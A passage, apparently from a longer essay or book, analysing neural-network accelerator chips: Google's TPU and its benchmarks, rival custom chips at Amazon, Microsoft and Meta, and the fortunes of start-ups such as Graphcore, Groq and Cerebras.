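The next list of inputs can enter one cycle after the first, so a busy grid finishes a list every cycle. This design, called a systolic array, saves energy because the chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times, and reading a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying.

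The multipliers work on 8-bit integers, and multiplying these can take a sixth of the energy and area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication. The chip keeps running totals in 32 bits to avoid overflow. It can also work with 16-bit numbers, but at half or a quarter of the speed.

At 700 million cycles a second, the grid does about 46 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or 92 trillion operations counting multiplications and additions separately. The chip has 28 megabytes of on-chip memory for inputs, totals and results, which takes up more of the silicon than the multipliers do.

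The TPU has only about a dozen instructions and mainly uses five, which read data from the server, read weights, multiply, apply the activation function and write the results back. The control circuits take up 2 per cent of the chip. Unlike a CPU, it has no caches or circuits for guessing the next instruction, so its running time is easy to predict.

The weights sit in separate, rather slow memory chips, which take about 1,350 cycles to deliver the 65,536 weights that fill the grid. The grid therefore stays busy only if the chip can use each set of weights on about 1,350 lists of inputs. Google's most heavily used type of network handled 200 requests at a time, so the grid should have been busy about 15 per cent of the time. The measured figure was 13 per cent.

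### The 2017 comparison

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six programs that Google ran for its users. Two were fully connected networks, like NetTalk. Two were LSTMs, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a summary of what came before, and two were convolutional networks. These three types of network made up 95 per cent of the inference work in Google's data centres. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, which Google had in the same data centres. The table gives speeds per chip relative to the CPU.

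| Program | Uses of each weight per fetch | Share of the TPU's peak speed | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 20 million weights | 200 | 13% | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected, 5 million | 168 | 11% | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| LSTM, 52 million | 64 | 4% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| LSTM, 34 million | 96 | 3% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional, 8 million | 2,888 | 93% | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Convolutional, 100 million | 1,750 | 15% | 2.7 | 71.0 |

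Weighted by how often Google ran each type of program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, but results varied widely between programs. On the smaller LSTM, the TPU was no faster than the GPU. On the larger convolutional network, it was 71 times as fast as the CPU, even though the program used only 15 per cent of the TPU's peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues draw a corollary to Amdahl's law from such cases, that a huge and cheap resource can be worth having even if a program uses little of it.

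Google does not publish what it pays for chips, so the paper uses power as a stand-in for cost. Per watt, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work as the CPU and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU, which is the source of the often-quoted range of 30 to 80 times. Those figures leave out the power used by the server that each card plugs into. With the server included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

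### Objections to the comparison

The K80 can be criticized as a weak comparison for the TPU because it was not designed for inference and had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues answer that they chose server chips available in early 2015, when Google was installing the TPU, and that cloud companies were still adding K80s to their services in September 2016. They ruled out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because those did not protect their internal memory against errors.

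The answer is a fair justification of Google's decision, but the TPU's lead soon shrank. Nvidia's P40, released in 2016, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The TPU's peak speed was 33 times that of one K80 chip but only about twice that of the P40. In April 2017 Nvidia replied to the paper in a blog post, stating that the P40 handled twice as many requests a second as the TPU within a 10-millisecond limit. The P40 used up to 250 watts, against 75 for the TPU, so by Nvidia's figures the TPU still did about 1.7 times as much work per watt.

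Jouppi and colleagues argue that the TPU could also have been improved. By their model, giving it the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled its speed while using an extra 10 watts. But Google had not built that chip, and the P40 was on sale.

Google also ran the CPU in floating point, which is slower than 8-bit arithmetic. It had an 8-bit version of only one program, which ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six programs had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24. Another complaint was that Google had switched off the K80's Boost mode, which raises the GPU's clock speed. On one LSTM, Boost made the GPU 1.4 times as fast but made it use 1.3 times the power, so performance per watt changed little.

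The time limit matters more than either of these. Google's developers required the larger fully connected network to answer 99 per cent of requests within 7 milliseconds. CPUs and GPUs run fastest with large batches, and within that limit they reached only about 40 per cent of their top speed, while the TPU reached 80 per cent. Without the limit, the TPU would have been about 8 times as fast as the GPU on this program instead of 17 times. Whether the limit makes the comparison fair depends on the buyer. It mattered to Google, whose users were waiting for answers, but it would not matter to a company sorting old photographs overnight.

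### What the owner of a large workload escapes

The main difference between Google and Adaptive Solutions was that Google did not have to find buyers for its chip, as Adaptive Solutions did for its $55,000 machine. Google had already calculated how much computing it would need, so it could compare the cost of designing a chip with what it would otherwise have to spend. It could also pay its manufacturers' prices instead of a GPU maker's. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team* reports that the team had limited staff and a limited budget, despite the number of engineers at Google.

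Google also knew which networks it ran. All nine papers on neural hardware at a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, which made up only about 5 per cent of Google's inference work. A start-up that used those papers to judge demand would have designed its chip for a small part of that work.

Inside knowledge has limits, however. Some people at Google suggested in 2014 that programs would collect requests into batches large enough to keep the grid busy. Developers turned out to want quick answers, and one team shortened its own limit from 10 milliseconds to 7 between 2014 and the day it moved to the TPU. Nor did Google foresee which networks it would be running a few years later. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, describe how the mix changed:

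| Type of network | Share of Google's work in 2016 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61% | not given |
| LSTM and other recurrent networks | 29% | under 0.5% |
| Transformer | none | 74% |

A chip hard-wired for LSTMs would have had almost nothing to run once transformers replaced them. The TPU remained useful because it fixed only matrix multiplication in silicon, which transformers also rely on. As a smaller hedge, Google's engineers added a unit called the SparseCore from the second generation on, to handle the large, mostly empty tables that recommendation systems use. It takes up about 5 per cent of the chip, and when transformers arrived, Google used it for other tasks too, such as combining results from many chips.

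Software was easier too. The six programs were only 100 to 1,500 lines long, and Google's developers had written them in TensorFlow, a framework that ran on both GPUs and TPUs, so they did not need to learn the chip. The tools still took time to mature. For the first 18 months the TPU needed all of its main on-chip buffer, until a better allocation program cut the requirement by more than 40 per cent. An outside customer might not have waited, but Google's developers were already getting answers many times faster than before.

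Google can change a TPU's instructions completely in each generation because it owns the software and can recompile old programs, according to *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Patterson, 2021). Makers of desktop processors cannot change instructions this freely, since customers expect programs they bought years ago to run. The instructions of Google's Ironwood TPU are more than 50 per cent wider than those of its 2017 chip. Google can also tune its models for a new TPU before anyone else has seen it, while GPU customers must wait for a new chip's release. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, observes that some of the lessons apply only to AI chips and some perhaps only to Google.

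### What it does not escape

Time spent outside the chip's own calculations limits the speedup from a TPU, just as it did with CNAPS. On the smaller fully connected network, exchanging data with the server took 76 per cent as long as the TPU's own work, so an infinitely fast TPU would have made that program at most 2.3 times as fast as it already was. Google reduces the problem by running whole networks on the TPU, and by buying TPUs only for programs that spend most of their time on networks. A software company selling to the public cannot choose its customers' programs.

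Rivals' chips also keep improving during the two to three years Google needs to design, manufacture and install a new one. Google has responded by releasing successors. The table compares its training chips with Nvidia GPUs of about the same date, in trillions of 16-bit operations a second.

| TPU | Year | Peak speed | Nvidia GPU | Peak speed | TPU as a share of the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
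| v2 | 2017 | 46 | V100, 2017 | 125 | 37% |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | A100, 2020 | 312 | 88% |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | H100, 2022 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 2,500 | 92% |

The TPU did not lead in peak speed in any of these years, although it became 50 times as fast over the period while Nvidia's chips became 20 times as fast. Google's advantage came partly from price and partly from how much of the peak a program can use. *TPU v4* (2023), also by Google, reports that systems of v4 chips trained networks 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as A100 systems of similar size. Since the v4 had a slightly lower peak, it must have used its peak 1.4 to 1.9 times as effectively. That lead is useful but far smaller than the factor of 15 in 2017.

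Google also had to fix its own early choices. The first TPU could not train networks because it lacked floating-point arithmetic. The second could, and it read its main memory at 700 billion bytes a second, against 34 billion for the first. *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning* (2019) found that the third generation ran some programs up to three times as fast as the second, more than its extra arithmetic could explain, because it also had more and faster memory.

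Google's TPU v4 was 2.1 times as fast as its v3, but about 40 per cent of the gain in performance per watt came from newer manufacturing technology, which any rival can also use. Google was also late to support 8-bit floating point. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Ironwood was the first TPU to support it directly, three years after Nvidia's H100.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

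Amazon is the furthest along of Google's imitators. Its chip division, Annapurna, designs Trainium neural chips and Graviton CPUs. The custom-chip business as a whole passed $25 billion in annual revenue by the summer of 2026 and was more than doubling every year, according to Chen (2026), *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*.

The best evidence that Trainium works comes from independent measurements by SemiAnalysis. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 when running models. The old objection that the GPU in the comparison is not the newest applies here too, because Nvidia is already shipping the GB300's successor, Vera Rubin. Amazon has also announced Trainium3SR, which gives each user quicker answers by using fast on-chip memory, as Adaptive Solutions chose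 to do in CNAPS.

Microsoft has had more trouble. It announced its first Maia chip in November 2023. In June 2025 The Information reported that the next one was at least six months late because of design changes, too few staff and high turnover. Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it gave 30 per cent more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. Performance per dollar has recently grown 49 per cent a year across the industry. At that rate a 30 per cent lead lasts about eight months, so a six-month delay would use up most of it.

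Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had cancelled an early inference chip after a small trial went badly, and in 2022 had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Meta's later MTIA chips started with a narrower job, choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. That workload suits a custom chip better than fast-changing language models do, because Meta knows it well and runs it constantly. For other work Meta now also uses Google's TPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes TPUs installed in Meta's own buildings.

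Tesla is not a cloud company, but it needed a lot of computing to train its self-driving software. It disbanded the team behind its Dojo training computer in August 2025, and Elon Musk said the following January that work on a successor would resume. Meta and Tesla both had large workloads and knew their own algorithms, the same advantages that helped Google, so those advantages do not guarantee a chip worth using.

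OpenAI announced in October 2025 that by the end of 2029 it would install 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. The first of these chips is Jalapeño. In October 2026 OpenAI said it also planned to buy TPUs, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### Selling to outsiders

After years of renting TPUs to cloud customers, Google began selling them in July 2026 for use on customers' own sites, though it still kept most of them for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By November it had nearly 100 TPU customers, and it announced two additions to its eighth generation. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*, the TPU 8tx keeps data isolated while the chip is processing it, for customers in regulated industries. The 8i Max puts two inference chips in one package, doubling arithmetic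 and memory speed. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, presents them as chips for AI agents.

A chip sold to other companies loses some of the protection of one built for internal use. Outside customers mostly write in PyTorch, so Google had to build TorchTPU. These customers also want help. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that a TPU system includes compilers, system software, storage and networking as well as the chip (Haranas 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). All this adds to the cost of each generation, which Google can spread over a workload that would justify the chip anyway, while a start-up has to pay for the same things out of sales.

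*Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon is also trying its Trainium chips in data centers it does not run and plans to offer complete systems in late 2027. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links the decision to sell to the supply of manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A company does not get priority for that capacity by having its own workloads to run on the chips.

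Anthropic is the most important outside customer for both companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. Other estimates are larger. Parekh ties roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to TPUs, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts all its TPU and GPU contracts at $800 billion, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the figure in its title. The totals probably count different contracts, and all of them cover several years.

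These commitments are good evidence that a demanding customer finds the chips usable. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 was spent on serving customers, and most of the rest went to research, where methods change fastest. However, Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs, and the filing does not show how much of that research ran on custom chips.

Anthropic's chip deals with Google and Amazon are weaker evidence of ordinary demand, because the sellers are helping to pay. Both companies have invested in Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design and make TPUs, has agreed to notes of up to $42 billion that cover Anthropic's chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic's revenue falls short of expectations,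 its suppliers will share the loss.

### How large custom chips are beside Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua, or about $463 billion a year at that rate. Amazon's $25 billion from chips, which includes CPUs, is about 5 per cent of that. Google does not publish a figure for TPUs. Kurian said in September that Google's TPU sales were twice those of its nearest rival among the big cloud companies, ServerNews reports in *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). If he was comparing them with Amazon's whole chip business, TPU sales would be about $50 billion a year, or some 40 per cent of Google Cloud's revenue. He may well have been comparing them with Trainium alone, so TPU sales are probably lower.

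Using the high figure, the two companies' combined chip revenue is about a sixth of Nvidia's. Their share isn't obviously rising, because although Amazon's chip revenue is more than doubling each year, Nvidia's also grew by 103 per cent.

Revenue understates custom chips' share of AI computing. Google uses most of its TPUs to run its own search engine and Gemini models, and its sales leave these out. Nvidia also has a larger profit margin, so a dollar of its revenue represents less computing. Computing capacity is a better measure. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia supplied about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon provided much of the rest. The estimate depends on guesses about how many chips Google and Amazon have made, since neither publishes full numbers.

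Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all still buy Nvidia's GPUs as well, partly because cloud customers ask for them.

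## Companies that sell neural chips to others

A start-up that designs a neural chip has to pay for development before finding buyers, without the guaranteed workload that Google had for the TPU. Many companies have tried this since about 2014. The table lists five whose records are fairly well documented.

| Company | Founded | First chip on sale | Money behind it | Sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
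| Nervana | 2014 | 2019 | Intel reportedly paid at least $350 million in 2016 | Not published | Intel dropped its training chip in 2020 |
| Habana | 2016 | 2018 | Intel paid about $2 billion in 2019 | Under $500 million in 2024 | Intel kept the next chip off the market |
| Graphcore | 2016 | 2018 | Nearly $700 million raised | $2.7 million in 2022 | SoftBank bought it in 2024 |
| Groq | 2016 | About 2020 | About $1.4 billion raised in 2024 and 2025 alone | About $500 million projected for 2025 | Nvidia licensed its technology for $17 billion |
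| Cerebras | 2016 | 2020 | About $1.9 billion raised by the end of 2025 | $510 million in 2025 | Sold shares to the public in May 2026 |

### Nervana and Habana at Intel

Nervana Systems, of San Diego, planned to start selling a chip for training neural networks in 2017. Intel bought the company in August 2016 and predicted in November that its technology would cut training times a hundredfold by 2020. The first version of the chip became a tool for software developers, and Intel did not launch a commercial training chip, the NNP-T, until November 2019. At the long-run rate of 36 per cent a year, rival hardware would have become 2.7 times as fast in the 39 months between the purchase and the launch. Nvidia's chips gained more speed than that in one step in 2017, when the company added tensor cores to the V100.

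A month after the launch, Intel bought Habana Labs, an Israeli company with its own training chip, Gaudi. Intel stopped developing the NNP-T early in 2020, so any customer who had prepared software for it had to start again.

Gaudi lasted longer, and its third generation looked cheap. In June 2024 Intel announced a price of $125,000 for a board with eight Gaudi 3 chips, or about $15,600 each. Each chip could do about 1,800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 1,000 trillion for Nvidia's H100. If an H100 cost $30,000, Gaudi 3 offered about 3.5 times as much peak speed per dollar. But that October Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that Gaudi would miss its sales target of $500 million for the year, which was less than half a per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. He blamed the changeover from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and problems with the software's ease of use.

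Gaudi could train many kinds of network, including transformers, and training is almost all neural arithmetic. So neither Amdahl's law nor algorithm specificity explains much of its failure. Intel could also afford the design cost, so the remaining explanations are timing and software. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs were faster than Gaudi 3 and went on sale within months of it. In January 2025 Intel said it would use Falcon Shores, the planned successor, only for internal testing.

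### Graphcore

Graphcore, of Bristol, sold a chip it called an intelligence processing unit (IPU). The 2020 version had 1,472 small cores, each running its own program, and 900 megabytes of on-chip memory. Because the cores did not have to work in step, the chip suited networks with irregular patterns of computation, which GPUs handle poorly.

Investors valued Graphcore at $1.7 billion in 2018, according to Silicon Republic's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore to focus on AI*, and at $2.8 billion in 2020, according to insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024). AI News reports that a Graphcore device beat Nvidia's A100 in 2020, and that in another case Graphcore's hardware halved the time needed for a drug-discovery task.

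Few customers bought Graphcore's chip, the IPU. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the company had sales of $2.7 million in 2022 and a pre-tax loss of $205 million. Sales had fallen 46 per cent in a year, which implies sales of about $5 million in 2021. In 2020 Graphcore had listed a machine with four IPUs at $32,450. At that price, its 2022 sales would equal about 83 machines.

Graphcore struggled partly because of timing. Its third chip, Bow, came out in March 2022 and did 350 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 12 per cent more than Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Six months later Nvidia released the H100, which was nearly three times as fast as Bow. Graphcore had released a new chip about every two years, but Nvidia was releasing them nearly as often and had far more money. Jon Peddie Research (2024) judged Graphcore's product business "just too late to market".

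The IPU's small memory was a second weakness. A language model with 70 billion one-byte weights would fill 78 IPUs. Graphcore's machines also had ordinary memory outside the chips, but it was much slower. Graphcore's sales fell before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the rush to large language models cannot have caused the fall. But the small memory may explain why Graphcore gained so little from the boom that followed.

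A more immediate cause of Graphcore's troubles was the loss of a few big buyers. Techzine reports that the company blamed "lower hardware sales to key strategic customers" and that a deal with Microsoft fell through. A smaller customer, the Dutch cloud company HyperAI, sued Graphcore for breach of contract in 2024. HyperAI's chief executive had thought in 2021 that Graphcore could beat Nvidia, but according to Techzine, HyperAI could not get technical support and became an Nvidia partner instead. By then Graphcore had cut its staff by a fifth, to 494, and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea.

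SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought Graphcore in July 2024 without disclosing the price. Bloomberg's sources put it at about $600 million, while *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (Shilov, 2024) cites reports of $400 million and $500 million. All three figures are consistent with the claim in *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (Sifted, 2024) that SoftBank paid less than investors had put in. Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, called the sale "a great outcome for our company" in its announcement (Graphcore, 2024). That may be true for the engineers, who kept their project and gained a rich owner.

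### The bet on on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras also relied on on-chip memory, but they found a use for which customers would pay extra: answering one user very quickly.

As with the H100, the speed a single user gets from Nvidia's newer B200 depends mostly on how fast the GPU reads weights from memory, about 8 trillion bytes a second. Reading a model's 70 billion one-byte weights for each token takes at least 8.75 milliseconds, so a single B200 can give one user at most about 114 tokens a second unless it uses shortcuts such as drafting several tokens at once.

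Jonathan Ross, who had helped design Google's first TPU, founded Groq and called its chip a language processing unit. Each chip has only 230 megabytes of memory but reads it at 80 trillion bytes a second. When a model with 70 gigabytes of weights is spread over enough chips, reading all the weights takes 0.875 milliseconds per token even if the chips read their shares one after another, so the limit is about 1,140 tokens a second.

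The model needs at least 305 Groq chips just to hold its weights. To coordinate them, Groq's compiler schedules every operation for a specific clock cycle in advance, so a chip can send data to its neighbour without first checking that the neighbour is ready. Xu and colleagues write that such designs can reduce control overheads and make response times predictable, but still use energy to move large amounts of data for every token.

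Cerebras, in California, fits much more memory on one chip by making the chip much larger. A factory normally prints many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across, then cuts them apart. Cerebras leaves one large square of the wafer uncut and connects the copies with extra wiring to form a single chip. In its share-sale prospectus, Cerebras (2026) gives the chip's area as 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times that of one of the two chips in a B200. The chip holds 44 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 21,000 trillion bytes a second, 2,625 times as fast as a B200.

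A chip of that size is certain to have flaws, so it has spare cores and routes data around the bad ones. The company wrote in its prospectus that, to its knowledge, nobody had built a processor this way before. Adaptive Solutions had done so on a smaller scale in 1991, with spare nodes on its CNAPS chips.

On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. Each bit normally needs six transistors, so 44 gigabytes would use about 2.1 trillion of the 4 trillion transistors on Cerebras's chip. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs two of these chips, which leaves 18 gigabytes for the records of conversations. A 100,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B would not fit, because its record takes about 33 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. One B200 has room for the weights and three such conversations, although it answers much more slowly. Cerebras can add more chips, but that is an expensive way to add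 memory.

#### How fast the answers come

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested services running Llama 4 Maverick in May 2025. The table shows the results Cerebras published. The last column is the time each service would take to write a 500-token answer.

| Service | Tokens a second for one user | Seconds for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 2,522 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia, eight Blackwell GPUs | 1,038 | 0.5 |
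| SambaNova, another maker of neural chips | 794 | 0.6 |
| Groq | 549 | 0.9 |
| Amazon | 290 | 1.7 |
| Google | 125 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 54 | 9.3 |

Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast as Nvidia's own system and 47 times as fast as Microsoft's service. In its prospectus, Cerebras claims a lead of "up to 15 times" over GPUs, but the table shows that such a figure depends heavily on which rival is chosen. Microsoft's speed was close to what customers could already buy, while Nvidia had tuned its system to set a record.

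The lead is also tiny compared with the 2,625-fold advantage in memory speed. Maverick uses about 17 billion weights for each token. One Cerebras chip could read them in less than a millionth of a second, but the measured speed was one token every 0.4 milliseconds. Nearly all that time must go to other work, such as arithmetic, waiting for one layer to finish before the next can start, and passing data between chips. By Amdahl's law, once memory is fast enough, making it faster barely increases the overall speed.

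Speed for one user also does not show the cost of serving many. At one byte per weight, Maverick's 400 billion weights fill ten Cerebras chips, which have about 36 times the silicon area of eight B200s, not counting the GPUs' separate memory chips. The Cerebras chips could serve many people at once, so the difference in cost per token is probably much smaller than the difference in area. Cerebras concedes that it sells "a premium solution" and that rivals may be cheaper by some measures.

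Speed matters most in work with many steps. An AI agent that writes 10,000 tokens during a task would need 4 seconds to generate them on Cerebras, about 10 on Nvidia's system and 34 on Amazon's service. In February 2026 OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras chips, and said it produced more than 1,000 tokens a second.

### Groq and its agreement with Nvidia

Groq's chip stayed in use longer than the time-to-market argument would lead one to expect. Groq used an old 14 nm process for it and was still running it in 2025, about five years after its launch. GPU memory speed grew by about 34 per cent a year, from 0.9 trillion bytes a second on the V100 of 2017 to 8 trillion on the B200 of late 2024. Groq had started so far ahead that its chip still read its memory ten times as fast as a B200.

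The small memory capacity of Groq's chips hurt the company more than the chips' age did. A customer needed hundreds of chips to run one large model, so hardly anyone could try the product cheaply. In 2024 Groq opened GroqCloud and largely stopped selling hardware. Customers sent it prompts over the internet and paid for the tokens that came back. They did not have to buy 305 chips or learn to use Groq's compiler, and many customers could share one installation.

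This worked better than selling chips, but less well than Groq had hoped. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* puts Groq's projected 2025 revenue at about $500 million. In July 2025, The Information reported that Groq had earlier forecast $2 billion.

On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology. Groq announced that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia, and that Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep GroqCloud running. The first reports, such as w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026), put the price at $20 billion. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia's annual report lists payments of $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year.

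Nvidia paid about 34 times Groq's projected revenue and 2.5 times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole company three months earlier. It probably did so partly to get the engineers and partly to offer fast answers itself without years of design work. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia took the licence to introduce its own product under the Groq name.

Groq's investors did very well from its deal with Nvidia, as Taalas's did when AMD bought that company. But the Groq deal also fits an older pattern in which makers of general-purpose processors adopt the best ideas from neural chips, as Intel did with MMX and Nvidia did with tensor cores. This time Nvidia had to pay, which suggests that it could not have copied the design quickly.

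### Cerebras

Cerebras is the main surviving independent company of the five. Its first systems were ready in 2020 and its second generation in 2022, and its founders write in the prospectus that "the market wasn't ready" and that their products "struggled to find a home". Revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025.

Most of that growth came from one country. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, provided 85 per cent of revenue in 2024. In 2025 G42 provided 24 per cent and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in the Emirates, provided 62 per cent. The two are related parties under accounting rules. All other customers together paid about $71 million in 2025, less than Nvidia earned in revenue every two hours by late 2026.

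Cerebras lost $146 million on its operations in 2025 but reported a net profit of $237.8 million because of a $363 million accounting gain on a forward contract. By the end of that year, its losses since its founding came to $905 million, almost exactly equal to its sales over the previous four years. Despite these losses, investors bought 30 million shares at $185 each in May 2026, raising $5.55 billion for the company. Cerebras had withdrawn an earlier plan to list its shares, as Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) recounts.

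#### What Cerebras changed

Like Groq, Cerebras moved from selling machines to selling access to them, opening an inference service in August 2024. *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million of the company's $210.8 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about two-thirds, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million over the same period, although Wheatley (2026), in the headline *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, credits chip revenue for a 17 per cent rise in the share price.

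Because it sells computing time, Cerebras, a little like Google, decides which models to support and has its own engineers tune them. Its compiler accepts PyTorch models directly, but cloud customers never have to use it. But Cerebras has to pay for the chips and data centres before it earns anything from them. Its prospectus lists as a risk that its data-centre leases usually run longer than its customers' contracts. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, was 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, against the 35.7 per cent that analysts expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026).

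Cerebras has also replaced its dependence on the Emirates with dependence on OpenAI. In January 2026 the two announced a contract worth more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 per cent interest to help it build this capacity. The two companies also agreed to design future models and chips together, which lowers the risk that OpenAI's models will stop suiting the hardware. Other customers still face that risk. Cerebras's prospectus says its software is tuned for certain kinds of model, mainly language models, and that supporting a very different design would take time. It also says that most developers design their models for GPUs.

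Amazon signed a preliminary agreement in March 2026 to put Cerebras systems in its data centres. Under the companies' plan, Amazon's Trainium chips process the prompt and Cerebras's chips generate the answer. The Cerebras chips then handle only the step they excel at, and their scarce on-chip memory isn't used for work that other chips do well.

In November 2026 Cerebras announced a deal with Microsoft. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said the deal could start producing revenue in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Cerebras also raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $940 million and $960 million, before some accounting deductions. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all design neural chips of their own, so Cerebras's largest new customers could become its competitors.

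### Manufacturing and memory supply

Some of these companies' difficulties may have had little to do with chip design. For example, they may not have been able to get enough chips made. Cerebras buys nearly all its manufacturing and components through individual purchase orders, and its suppliers have not committed to reserve capacity. TSMC makes chips for both Cerebras and Nvidia, and Nvidia is a far larger customer. According to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Nvidia held $25.8 billion of inventory in April 2026, about 50 times Cerebras's revenue for 2025.

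Supply problems do not explain the failures, however. Graphcore sold so few machines that a chip shortage could hardly have held it back. Groq used an older manufacturing process that Nvidia did not need for its best GPUs. Groq and Cerebras also used on-chip memory, so they did not have to compete with makers of large GPUs for stacked memory when it was scarce. For Cerebras, supply is more a risk than a present obstacle, since it forecast sales of $310 million to $330 million for the last quarter of 2026, at least a third more than in the previous quarter.

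### Buyers' fear that the supplier will fail

A neural chip needs continuing software updates to stay useful, so buyers have to consider whether its maker will still exist in five years. Graphcore said in October 2023 that it needed new money "within months", so a cloud company choosing its IPU that autumn would have been taking a large risk, however fast the chip was. Buyers' fears about a maker's survival can cause it to fail, because lost sales leave less money for support.

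Intel's customers did not have to fear that it would go bankrupt, but it still ended the NNP-T within months of launching it. A big parent company therefore offers buyers less security than it seems to, since their security depends on whether the chip is important to the parent.

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras shows how a powerful customer can protect itself. OpenAI may cancel some or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses its delivery dates. If the agreement ends for almost any reason other than OpenAI's own breach, OpenAI can take control of what remains of its loan to Cerebras and may demand early repayment. HyperAI, which had no such terms, went to court. This difference may help explain why the surviving sellers have a few huge customers rather than many mid-sized ones.

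### Nvidia's prices and conduct

Nvidia's prices leave room for rivals. Its gross margin was 75 per cent in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia, so for every $100 of sales it spent $25 on making the products. The margin would be far lower if Nvidia were selling below cost to drive out competitors. Habana's Gaudi 3 was much cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs on paper, but it still sold poorly.

Nvidia's margin would let it halve its prices and still keep half its revenue as gross profit, though it has not had to do so. Cerebras has a 20 per cent margin, so a price cut of one-fifth would leave it with no gross profit. Its margin may improve as its new data centres fill up, but investors in any neural chip have to allow for a price war. Nvidia can also outspend its rivals on design. In the quarter to April 2026 it spent $6.3 billion on research and development, which means that its average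 weekly spending nearly equalled Cerebras's revenue for all of 2025.

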